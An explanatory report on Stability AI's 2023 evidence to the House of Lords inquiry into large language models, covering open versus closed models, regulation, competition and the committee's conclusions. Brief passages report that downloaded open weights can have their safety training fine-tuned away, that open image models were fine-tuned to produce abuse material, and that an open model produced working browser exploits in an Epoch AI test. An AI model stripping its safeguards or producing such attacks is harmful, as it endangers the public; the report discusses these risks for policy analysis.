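# Stability AI's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

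## What was the inquiry, and who spoke for Stability AI?

In 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, ran an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. Stability AI, a London company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, sent a written submission, numbered LLM0078, and its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, answered questions at the first public hearing on 12 September 2023. The company wanted UK policy to allow models that anyone can download and adapt, and it opposed requiring developers to license copyrighted work before training on it. The committee published its conclusions on 2 February 2024.

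### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a small group of members who investigate a subject for their chamber. This one had thirteen members, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired it, and its remit covers the media, digital and creative industries. It can hear witnesses, publish their evidence and recommend action to ministers, who by convention reply in writing. It cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations.

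The government replied to the report on 2 May 2024, three months after its publication, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Stowell wrote back the same day and called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" (UK Parliament, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*). The inquiry closed on 21 November 2024 with a debate in the Lords. Stowell's motion asked the House to "take note" of the report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), and a motion of this kind does not change the law.

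The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023 and its call for evidence ran until September, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the trade association techUK. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reprinted the call in its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024, HL Paper 54). The call contained six main questions about the next one to three years, covering the technology's direction, its risks and opportunities, the government's plans, the regulators' expertise, the options for intervention and the approaches of other countries. One sub-question was about what would happen if open-source models, Stability AI's own field, proliferated. None of the six main questions mentioned copyright, and the call's introduction noted only that intellectual property rights over training data were uncertain, but the final report had a full chapter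 on the subject.

Two days after the first hearing, Stowell wrote to ten regulators to ask how ready they were to oversee AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its thirteenth and last hearing on 28 November, with the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, according to its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day. The committee heard 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, and its members visited Google, University College London and the software firm Intuit in December.

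Much of the questioning concerned the government's White Paper of March 2023, which proposed that existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, rather than creating a new AI regulator. They would be guided by five shared principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) that had no statutory force. A central team of officials would coordinate the regulators. Copyright, computing power and skills were outside the White Paper's scope.

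### Written and oral evidence

In written evidence, the author decides what to stress and how to argue it. The committee publishes each submission under a reference number, which it cites in the footnotes of its report. A good submission can shape the committee's vocabulary. For instance, the committee used the term "open access" in line with the definitions in *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, by six Oxford University researchers (Bean, Kirk and colleagues).

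In oral evidence, committee members question witnesses on the record and can press them for fuller answers. The other witnesses hear everything and may disagree. The footnotes cite oral evidence by question number, so "Q 4" means the fourth question of the whole inquiry. At the first hearing, for example, Baroness Harding of Winscombe observed that the advisory board of a new government taskforce had no ethicist on it, and the taskforce's chair asked for patience because the team was eleven weeks old. The committee's report later urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the taskforce's successor.

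Three other witnesses appeared with Brooks on 12 September. Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that year to examine the most advanced models. He argued that the state needed enough expertise of its own to stop companies "marking their own homework" on safety. Jean Innes was about to become chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. She said twelve years had passed between the first birth by in vitro fertilisation and the 1990 Act that regulated the field, and that nobody would have that long to regulate AI. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, spoke for himself and not for the university. He said the choice between open and closed models and the choice of business model to fund them would steer the technology.

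Brooks was the only one of the four to speak for a company. Hogarth had invested in AI businesses and had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build such models, and the committee questioned him about this in public. The hearing covered eleven questions, and nine members attended.

### Open, closed and base models

The argument over open models is about what happens to a model once its developer has trained it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. The first and most expensive round needs a lot of data and produces a base model, a general-purpose model that others can build on. Brooks told the committee that GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, had cost about $100 million to train and develop. Fine-tuning is a further, much cheaper round that adapts an existing model to a task or style of behaviour, and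 the quality of the data matters more than the quantity.

Developers of open models publish the weights, so others can run the models on their own machines and change them. If the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through a service, the model is closed.

Facebook's parent company Meta, for example, paid for the base model Llama 2 and published its weights in 2023, so other companies could copy and fine-tune it. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-4. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript of the 12 September hearing, records Brooks saying that Stability AI's team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 "within a matter of days". The company then released its version, which people downloaded about 300,000 times in a month. Brooks added that it had been the best-performing open language model in the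 world for a while, though he named no test or ranking.

Openness comes in degrees. The committee avoided the phrase "open source", whose meaning is disputed, and used "open access" instead. It also reprinted a six-step scale, from "fully closed" to "fully open", by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Stability AI championed openness, but the scale places its flagship product, Stable Diffusion, near the closed end, under "gradual/staged release", beside OpenAI's older GPT-2.

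### Stability AI in 2023

Brooks introduced his employer as "a global AI company based here in the UK". Stability AI made models for text, images, video and audio, and it was committed to releasing them openly, as it had told the US Congress that May in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023). Brooks said that its image model, Stable Diffusion, had been trained on 2 billion images and accounted, "by some estimates", for about 80% of all AI-generated images. He did not say who made these estimates, so the figure is best read as the company's own claim about its reach.

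The company had a smaller presence in language models. Apart from the Llama 2 adaptation, Brooks could point to one of its language models that researchers had tried to provoke into unsafe behaviour at a public testing event in Las Vegas the month before. When members asked about creators' rights, his practical examples were about images. The committee could use them because its terms allowed it to look at other generative AI in less depth, but they were evidence about a related technology rather than language models.

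Stability AI gave its models away, and publishing weights brings in no money by itself, so the company had to sell something related to them. Brooks touched on this in passing when he said that the company labelled AI-generated images made through "our computing platform". That suggests a hosted service, in which customers use the model on the company's machines instead of running it themselves.

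Such a business has a stake in the rules because it needs the freedom to publish weights and a cheap supply of training data. A costly approval process or a duty to buy licences would burden it more than it would a rival the size of Google or Microsoft. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the case on each side was "shaped in part by stakeholders' particular interests", which applies equally to the developers of closed models.

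Stability AI had already presented its position in Washington by the time the Lords committee heard it in September 2023. In May, the company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, sent US senators a paper on the value of open models, which the company publicised in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*. On 12 July, Brooks testified on copyright before a Senate subcommittee. The background section of that testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Brooks, 2023), opens with the claim that open technology drives "transparency, competition, and innovation". Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* uses much the same language.

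Stability AI has since moved away from language models, the subject of the inquiry. In June 2026 its website offered models for images, video, audio and 3D objects, but had no language category. It also advertised business services, including a "Brand Studio", paid access for software developers and a licence for customers to run the models on their own machines. That licence shows how the company makes money more clearly than anything in the 2023 testimony quoted above.

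### LLM0078 and its place in the report

The written submission answered the July call for evidence. It existed by 12 September, when Brooks referred at the hearing to "our written evidence". He said it gave examples of specialised models that developers had adapted for particular tasks. The committee's list of witnesses gives the submission's number, LLM0078, but no date or length. The body of the committee's report cites the submission for three points, and a reader relying on the report alone can attribute only those three to it. The report's other references to the company are based on Brooks's spoken answers or, in one case, on Solaiman's scale.

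| Place in the report | What the committee wrote | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 3 | Stable Diffusion is an example of gradual or staged release | Solaiman's scale |
| Paragraph 20 | Open models will probably not outclass the best closed ones within three years, but will suit users who do not need the best | LLM0078, with three other sources |
| Paragraph 35 | Weak action on digital competition let a few firms dominate, and the government should not repeat the mistake with AI | Brooks, Q 8 |
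| Paragraph 185 | Digital markets show the value of acting before damaging practices become normal | LLM0078 alone |
| Paragraph 234 | Limits on access to data risk worse or more biased models | Brooks, Q 4, with Meta and Microsoft |
| Paragraph 237 | "Fair use", a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, protects the company's activities | Brooks, Q 4 |
| Paragraph 250 | The company lets owners opt out of training; a duty to obtain licences first would stifle AI development and push it abroad | LLM0078 |
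| Appendix 2 | Brooks appears as a witness for questions 1–11, and Stability AI as a source of both oral and written evidence | The committee's own list |

The committee wrote "Stability AI said" for both Brooks's words in paragraph 237 and the submission's in paragraph 250, so readers have to check the footnotes to tell them apart. The source for paragraph 146, on how openness speeds up both improvement and misuse, is less clear. Its footnote cites question 10, from the hearing at which Brooks appeared, but names no witness.

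Paragraph 185 is easy to overlook because the company's name appears only in the footnote. It is also the only place where the committee drew a general lesson about regulation from LLM0078 alone. Three of the six numbered paragraphs in the table are in the chapter on copyright, a subject that the questions in the call for evidence did not cover.

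## What did Stability AI say about open models, and did the committee agree?

Brooks argued in oral evidence, mainly in his answers to Q 3 and Q 10, that open models would bring AI into ordinary use across the economy and that companies could release them safely. The committee accepted most of the first point but was much less sure of the second. It declined to favour open or closed models, rejected a ban on open ones, and asked for a review of what developers can safely publish. It also forecast, citing Stability AI's written submission among its sources, that open models would not outclass the best closed ones within three years, and so far they have not.

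### Three trends and the models behind them

Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality over the next three years. Hogarth said the computing power used per model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, Brooks replied that this "arms race" for size overlooked three trends that would matter at least as much for the spread of AI through the economy.

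Brooks began with open base models because, he said, the $100 million cost of GPT-4 was an insurmountable barrier to entry. Hogarth gave the same round figure for a frontier model at the end of the hearing, and neither man cited a source. An open base model lowers that barrier because someone else has already paid for it. Brooks's example was "the most powerful open language model", which had come out the week before with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. He said it rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

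Brooks didn't name the model, but the date and the funder suggest he meant Falcon 180B. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, announced it on 6 September and said it ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open language models. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) put it "just ahead" of Meta's Llama 2, with four times as much computation used in training, and warned that the licence allowed commercial use only on very restrictive terms. The research group Epoch AI later combined many benchmark results into one score. Falcon 180B scores 107 in Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B*, while a Stability AI model dated 20 July 2023 scores 110. The model Brooks ranked first may therefore have been slightly weaker than his own company's.

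That July model is very probably the Llama 2 fine-tune he used to illustrate his second trend, a "Cambrian explosion" of specialised models. Such models could perform better, or more safely, at a particular task such as running a chatbot. Stability AI first released the model under the codename FreeWilly2, then renamed it Stable Beluga 2. Brooks's claim that it had led the world's open language models for a time has some outside support. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source LLM FreeWilly outperforms Meta's Llama 2* placed it at the top of the list of open models. It scored about four points higher than Llama 2 on average, although Llama 2 kept a slight lead on MMLU, a widely used test of general language understanding.

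The figure of 300,000 downloads comes only from Brooks, and people may download a model without using it. He also didn't mention the licence. In *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023), Stability AI described both models as "research experiments" and released them for non-commercial purposes only. So a small business could study the model Brooks presented as a British success, but couldn't build a product on it under that licence.

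Brooks gave no example of his third trend, small language models that people can train on a desktop computer or run on a smartphone. He told US senators in similar terms that open models may be hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, gave an example when he appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November. He said that Meta's first Llama model had needed a great deal of computing capacity, and that outside developers had since got it running on a laptop. The trend has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of the best models within a year as of August 2025.

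The committee lists all three trends among its own expectations in paragraphs 18 to 20 of its report. In its footnotes, it also credits other bodies for them, chiefly the Royal Academy of Engineering. The committee included an estimate from Epoch that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years, which would make the barrier Brooks described much higher.

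### The case for openness

Baroness Featherstone asked at Q 10 whether power would lie with the big technology companies or with open-source AI. Brooks said it was "not either/or", and that closed models would go on "pushing the edge of the envelope". But he expected language models to become critical infrastructure that people would depend on for essential services and for finding information, and he didn't want two or three companies to control it. He said open models had three benefits.

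One of Stability AI's arguments for open models was that users can inspect them. A hospital that wants a chatbot, for example, can look inside an open model and check its risks and performance before using it. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, made the same point to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November. He argued that if a few engineers in one part of the world define safety, they will miss problems that a larger number of testers would find. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that researchers needed access to the models to improve them, and that some researchers feared losing it.

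Two other witnesses at that hearing doubted that openness does this much. John McDermid, professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, said he would learn nothing from two billion weights. He wanted to know what the training data contained and whether it matched the setting where the model would be used. Published weights don't reveal this, and a developer can release them while keeping the data secret. Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, said academics had for years documented biases by race, gender and age in open facial recognition software, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. Inspection helps when someone then fixes the problems, but an open model may have no one responsible for doing so.

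Brooks's second benefit was a lower cost of entry, because a small business can build on an open model instead of spending £10 million or £100 million to train its own. He called the third "strategic independence". A company or public body that runs an open model in-house keeps its data and its control of the system, instead of giving up both to a provider on the other side of the world. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models*, a paper suggesting amendments to the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that frontline organisations can best decide how to use the technology.

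Hogarth largely agreed on these two points. He said that closed systems help the leading company extend its lead, because having the best model attracts the customers and capital to build the next one. He also asked whether the government would want to feed sensitive taxpayer data into a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, when it could control one itself.

### The risks Brooks conceded

Brooks volunteered that open models have a weakness, because responsibility is split among several organisations and it becomes unclear who should deal with which risk. A government might pay for the training, one developer might fine-tune the result, and another might build the tool that people use. OpenAI, by contrast, trains its model, hosts it and builds the chatbot, so one company is responsible for the whole product.

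Evidence from later witnesses showed that open models make liability harder to assign. McDermid thought manufacturers should be liable, because these systems are too complex to pass liability on to users, but he said the question got harder once a user had retrained the model. Open models are meant to let users do this. Koshiyama recalled a large IT company that defended closed systems because the seller could pay for independent testing and accept liability if something went wrong.

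Asked what government should do, Brooks separated three kinds of risk that he said people often confuse.

| Kind of risk | His examples | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable deployment | An unreliable chatbot giving financial advice | Sector regulators set minimum standards of reliability and transparency, and require proof that a product meets them |
| Dangerous new capabilities, typically in the largest models | Helping someone to make a dangerous biological molecule | Developers put the model through a robust evaluation before any public release, with an important role for government |
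| Intentional misuse | Unsafe content, disinformation, attacks on flaws in software | Developers train the model against unsafe behaviour, applications filter requests and answers, and online platforms detect harmful content |

The second remedy, evaluating models before release, was a concession from a company whose business depended on publishing model weights, because some models might fail and never be published. Brooks said "perhaps" when he described the step from evaluation to release, and he did not say who would make that decision.

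His third remedy is the weakest, and it covers the risk on which open and closed models differ most. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune away the safety training and run the model without the filters. The remaining safeguard is detection by online platforms, which may catch a fake video but does nothing to stop an attack on a computer. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was research, not a crime, and closed models can find such attacks too, but their developers can watch for abuse and cut off an account.

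Brooks also told the committee that the White House would announce within a few hours that Stability AI had signed its voluntary AI commitments. He said these included fine-tuning a model to avoid unsafe behaviour before release and tagging AI-generated content so that platforms could recognise it. He offered this as evidence that "you can have open and safe". But in its report, the committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models and wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve".

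### Hogarth's warning and the companies' objections

Hogarth had answered the same question just before Brooks, who said he agreed with a lot of what Hogarth said, though much of it was uncomfortable for him. Hogarth warned members not to be swayed by the pleasant sound of the word "open". He said companies had long used openness as a business strategy, as Google did when it developed Android to catch up with Apple's iPhone. A firm gives away one layer of a technology to undercut a rival and makes its money on another layer. Hogarth saw much to welcome in Meta's Llama and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, but he also saw a commercial aim in both.

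On safety, he said that a closed system gives a government something closer to an "off switch", whereas nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. He pointed out that biologists do their riskiest work on pathogens in secure laboratories, not in the open. He also said that malicious users had already fine-tuned open image models to generate child sexual abuse material, but he didn't name the models. Brooks, whose company made the best-known open image model, referred to this only as "unsafe content" when giving examples of intentional misuse.

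On the same point, Google DeepMind argued in written evidence that users can get round any safeguards once a model is openly available, and that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible". Microsoft's Owen Larter, who appeared beside Sherman in November, said that Microsoft published some open models itself and that there was a place for them. He worried about the next generation of the most capable models, which somebody might use for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon more easily. For these models, he wanted great caution about open release and a licensing regime for developers. Sherman objected that only large companies could afford to get a licence. He preferred a duty on developers to assess their models and document the results for a regulator to check.

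The witnesses' positions overlapped. Larter and Brooks both wanted very capable models tested before release, and Sherman accepted that open release was sometimes wrong. None of them could offer a remedy if a released model proved unsafe. When Baroness Stowell asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model like any other faulty product, Sherman talked about care before release, guidance for users and licence terms. Solaiman said at her hearing that Hugging Face could remove weights from its platform, which stops new downloads from there but does not affect copies people already have.

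### What the committee concluded

In paragraphs 30 to 34 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee compared open and closed models. It associated closed models with the most advanced capabilities, but found that they gave other businesses fewer chances to examine and experiment with the technology. It found that open models tended to be cheaper and more accessible, but that they lagged on broad sets of benchmarks and their developers had fewer ways to recall or repair a harmful product. The committee wrote that powerful models without guardrails might pose credible risks, while a market dominated by closed models would bring overreliance, single points of failure and concentrated power.

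The committee therefore wanted a "nuanced and iterative approach", close to what several witnesses had asked for. OpenUK (2024), which speaks for open technology in the UK, told the committee that opening up AI would break lock-in and allow competition. It likened the differences between types of openness to those between cars and lorries. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, warned against rules that exempted open models from obligations that others had to meet. The committee recommended that the government back neither side, make competition an explicit aim and avoid stifling low-risk open models.

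The committee left the riskier open models to its chapter on security, where paragraphs 143 to 148 deal with "uncontrollable proliferation". Here it sounded closer to Hogarth than to Brooks. It noted that developers could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Its source was Koala, a chatbot that academics had made by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama, so the figures are for adapting an existing model, not building one from scratch. But the committee was worried about cheap adaptation. It said there was no "undo" function if a serious fault came to light, no central registry to show where a released model had come from, and little prospect of supervising the many models that would be hosted abroad.

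The committee did not conclude that closed models were safe, because spies, hackers and disgruntled employees had broken into well-protected systems before and might get hold of a closed model's weights. Viscount Camrose, the minister, told the committee that he would be very much in favour of open models if someone could freeze them in their current state, but he feared what the next generation would let malicious people do.

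The committee found "a credible security risk" from the spread of highly capable open models, but judged that a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. Instead it asked the AI Safety Institute, the successor to Hogarth's taskforce, to find ways to identify and track models after release, set standard expectations for their documentation, and review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. The review left it uncertain whether developers could keep publishing those types of model openly, which was the freedom Stability AI most needed.

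In public, Stowell stressed the favourable part of the committee's view of open models. In remarks that appear in OpenUK's *Open source must be part of AI future* (2024), she said that open source "must be part of the future" and that UK businesses needed it to compete.

### The three-year forecast

The forecast in paragraph 20 was that, "if judged on a suite of benchmarks", open models would not outclass the leading closed ones but would suit users with more modest needs. The footnote lists LLM0078 with the Royal Academy of Engineering's evidence and two articles from the technology press, so readers can't tell which part came from Stability AI. It was a modest forecast for a company that championed openness to support. The forecast's three-year period, counted from the report's publication, ends in February 2027.

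The prediction has held so far, with about two months to go. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored just under 152, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just over 159. The gap of 8 points was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch estimated that the lag was six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

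The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also cautioned that people often test open models through outside hosting services, which may run them badly and make them look worse than they are.

The forecast came closest to failing on a different measure, Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to the venture capitalist Tom Tunguz, closed models led by an enormous margin in 2023. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, open and closed models were about even for nearly a year, before closed models took the lead again in 2026.

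If anything, the second half of the prediction was too cautious. Kimi K2.6 scores about 25 points more than the original GPT-4, the closed model that Brooks used in 2023 to show what newcomers could never afford. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and the newer Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. Agentic tasks are those a model carries out over many steps by itself. Open models now suit many users with demanding work.

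Neither Brooks nor the committee foresaw that the leading open models of 2026 would come from the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2023 Brooks named the government of Abu Dhabi, Meta and his own company, Stability AI, as developers of open models. Meta, which had defended openness before the committee, did not release the weights of its Muse Spark model when it launched the model in April 2026. Epoch lists Muse Spark as available only through Meta's service.

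This changes the argument about independence. A British hospital that runs Kimi on its own machines keeps its data and its copy of the model, as Brooks promised. Epoch records the weights of Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, unlike those of Falcon 180B or Stable Beluga 2. But the hospital would depend on a company in China for the next version, rather than one in the San Francisco Bay Area. It would also need a lot of machines, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with Falcon's 180 billion.

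## What did Stability AI ask the government to do?

Brooks supported the White Paper and asked for three additions: competition as a stated aim, public investment beyond the largest models, and clarity on intellectual property. The committee adopted the first almost in his words, but left out his preference for openness. It also came close to adopting the second, though mainly because of evidence from others. Conservative and Labour ministers both spoke in favour of competition and left it to the competition regulator to promote it.

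The Bishop of Leeds asked how the government should balance risk against opportunity (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript, Q 8). Brooks replied that Stability AI completely supported the White Paper because the risk of a language model depends on where it is used. He said safety and fairness mean different things for an NHS chatbot and a social media widget, so he wanted the regulator in each field to set the reliability requirements.

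Brooks had explained the idea at Q 4 by comparing AI with doctors and lawyers. The bodies that certify these professionals require their advice to meet a minimum standard reliably, not to be right every time. But he conceded that nobody yet had good benchmarks for AI in sensitive settings, so regulators would have lacked the tests they needed.

This approach also suited his employer, because placing the main duties on the bank or hospital that uses a model leaves fewer for the company that published it. Donelan (2024), the science secretary who signed the government's response to the committee, acknowledged that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arose during a model's training and that they could not fully understand.

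The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the White Paper's approach. That November, its science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that existing regulators would still oversee AI in their own sectors. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, but Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026.

### Competition as an explicit objective

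Brooks first asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". He said that for 20 years there had been "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers" in the digital economy. He saw a serious risk of repeating that mistake with AI.

The count was rhetorical, since smaller search engines and cloud companies exist, but the committee quoted it to illustrate a worry about first-mover advantage, in which an early lead becomes lasting market power. The evidence on AI was more mixed. The committee noted that many leading AI developers had started outside the big technology firms, although the market had since shown signs of consolidation, and it called the future level of competition uncertain.

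In paragraph 41, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective". Brooks had used the same wording, but with "open innovation and competition" as the objective. His version could have committed ministers to favouring developers who publish their models. The committee ruled that out in its next sentence by declining to back either open or closed models. It did want to protect low-risk open models, but that would not help Stability AI with any model that regulators considered high-risk.

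The committee based its position partly on the structure of British industry. The UK had about 3,170 AI companies, of which 60% were micro-businesses, 28% were small and only 4% were large. Few were likely to build language models, but more might use such models to improve their products, and those that did would benefit from a choice of open and closed suppliers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, had also concluded that a healthy market needed both open and closed models at the frontier.

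### Investment behind the frontier

Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked Brooks about Hogarth's taskforce at Q 6. He welcomed the taskforce and Hogarth's appointment but thought the government's focus was too narrow. He said that since the taskforce began, France had directed €40 million to open-source development and €500 million to grassroots work on language models. At Q 8 he added that the French and Emirati governments were "putting their money where their mouths are". He implied that Britain was concentrating on frontier models from a handful of companies, all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

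Brooks overlooked Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although he had just used it as his example of a frontier developer. His comparison of budgets was also imprecise, because the taskforce's £100 million was only part of British spending. The government had announced £900 million for computing power that March. But a later estimate supports his broader point. Baroness Stowell told the Lords in 2024 that the French government had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than the UK government.

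Brooks argued that most businesses would need small models they could build in-house, rather than frontier models. He asked the government for sustained investment in standards, research and computing infrastructure, both for companies that train models and for those that use or adapt them. The government had promised an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a quintillion calculations a second. Brooks called this "very promising" but said it would take years, and he wanted immediate investment.

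Hogarth defended the taskforce's priorities by saying it would deal with national security first and opportunities later. The committee was not convinced, and said in paragraph 80 that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It pointed out that ministers had launched the taskforce in April 2023 to build British capability. By mid-September they had renamed it after frontier AI and disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits. In paragraph 81, the committee called for a more positive vision and for funding that supported responsible innovation, and warned that the UK otherwise risked depending on a few overseas companies.

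This criticism overlaps with Brooks's, but he objected to a focus on the biggest models and the committee to a focus on the most serious dangers. The government could have addressed the committee's complaint by helping DeepMind grow, which would not have helped Stability AI.

The committee also differed from Brooks on who should pay for computing power. He wanted more public investment. In paragraph 92, the committee welcomed the government's existing commitments and said more was needed, but doubted that the state could afford to keep up. Microsoft alone planned to spend £2.5 billion on its British data centres over three years. The committee therefore recommended incentives for private investment. In paragraph 93, it was closer to Brooks, asking for researchers and smaller businesses to have access to high-end computing facilities on fair terms.

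### A sovereign model

Brooks had argued that public bodies could keep control of their data by running open models themselves. The committee went further in paragraphs 105 to 107 and asked the government to explore a sovereign LLM, a model under the state's own control. It considered three ways to get one:

- **Buy a commercial model.** This would be quick and cheap, but the government would have too little oversight of its safeguards and would depend on the supplier.
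- **Build one from scratch.** This would give the government more control, but would require expensive, high-risk research to which it may be poorly suited.
- **Commission an outside developer.** The government would set the safety and ethical standards and run the finished model on its own secure machines. Departments could then fine-tune smaller versions.

The committee thought the third option might work best. Epoch estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300–600 million, while renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40–100 million.

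The committee didn't assess Brooks's cheaper route, adapting an existing open model, as a separate option. Camrose saw advantages in a sovereign model "in principle" but wanted more evidence. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he first wanted to know what the next models could do that was not available elsewhere on good commercial terms.

### Who else asked for the same things

Several other witnesses and organisations wanted more competition and broader investment. Lawrence recalled that open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet. He said that big technology companies now wanted closed systems because they did not want to be challenged in the same way. OpenUK had made a similar argument about lock-in. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* that open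 source freed academics from the restrictions of commercial licences, and noted that developing LLMs took substantial computing resources.

The committee's footnotes give the best indication of how much each recommendation owes to Stability AI.

| Recommendation | Brooks's closest request | Others the committee cited on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit objective (paragraph 41) | The same aim in nearly the same words (Q 8) | Lawrence, the CMA |
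| Rebalance the strategy (81) | Invest beyond frontier models (Q 6, Q 8) | Computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, the Open Data Institute, Draief of Mozilla.ai, the Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Expand computing power and give fair access (92–93) | Fund infrastructure for the whole industry (Q 8) | Andreessen Horowitz, Google DeepMind's Zoubin Ghahramani, Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult |
| Explore a sovereign model (107) | Run open models in-house (Q 10) | The government's former AI Council, the Open Data Institute, Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague |
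| Guard against regulatory capture (49) | None at Q 8 | Lawrence, OpenUK, Andreessen Horowitz |

Only the competition recommendation is clearly linked to Brooks, and the committee also quoted Lawrence at length in the next paragraph. The footnotes on strategy, computing power and the sovereign model cite neither Brooks nor LLM0078. Brooks spoke at the committee's first hearing, so his evidence may still have influenced members, but they had ample support for those recommendations without it.

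Computer Weekly reported that OpenUK shortlisted Stowell, Lawrence and Stability AI for the same award for work in artificial intelligence.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve particular companies instead of the public. The committee said this could happen with AI if companies lobbied for rules that suited them, or if officials without technical knowledge relied on a small circle of industry experts. Either could produce rules that keep new competitors out, which was also Sherman's objection to licensing.

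Most of the warnings the committee quoted were about established technology companies. Lawrence saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", and Andreessen Horowitz feared a "government-protected cartel" that used speculative claims about AI risk to escape competition. The committee applied the warning to both open and closed developers, writing that each side was seeking "a beneficial regulatory framework". Its examples were the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Alliance, which promoted open science and was backed by Meta and IBM.

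By that standard, Brooks was lobbying too. An official commitment to "open innovation" would have helped his employer, whatever its benefits for the public.

In paragraph 49, the committee recommended stronger safeguards against regulatory capture within the science department and the regulators. Officials could measure how new policies affected competition, invite outsiders to criticise them, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. The committee also wanted more technical training for officials. When members had asked Camrose what his department was doing about capture, he had talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but offered no new safeguards.

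### What ministers did

In the government's response, Donelan agreed that open-source AI would help competition but did not adopt the objective in paragraph 41, pointing instead to a bill that would give the CMA new powers over digital markets. On capture, she described only how the AI Safety Institute handled its researchers' conflicts of interest. She turned down a sovereign LLM for now because the market was immature and building one might not be feasible. But she said the government was working to improve open models for its own use, which was close to the approach Brooks had described.

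Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that competition should be part of the design and review of every new AI policy and standard. She was disappointed by the answer on capture and said safeguards had to go beyond declarations of interest. In a letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) wrote that competition in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. That objective covered digital markets in general, whereas the committee had asked for a specific commitment in AI policy. Donelan named OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub among the open-source organisations her department was consulting, but not Stability AI.

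Brooks's warning came up again when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. According to Hansard, Stowell credited Stability AI with the point about repeating past mistakes, and Lord Knight of Weymouth repeated Brooks's count of search, social media and cloud companies. Stowell again asked for competition to be an explicit objective, and wanted the new Labour government to "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it". Vallance pointed to the competition legislation Donelan had cited, which had since become law. Lord Kamall asked for the government's thinking on open and closed models, but Vallance did not address this in his speech.

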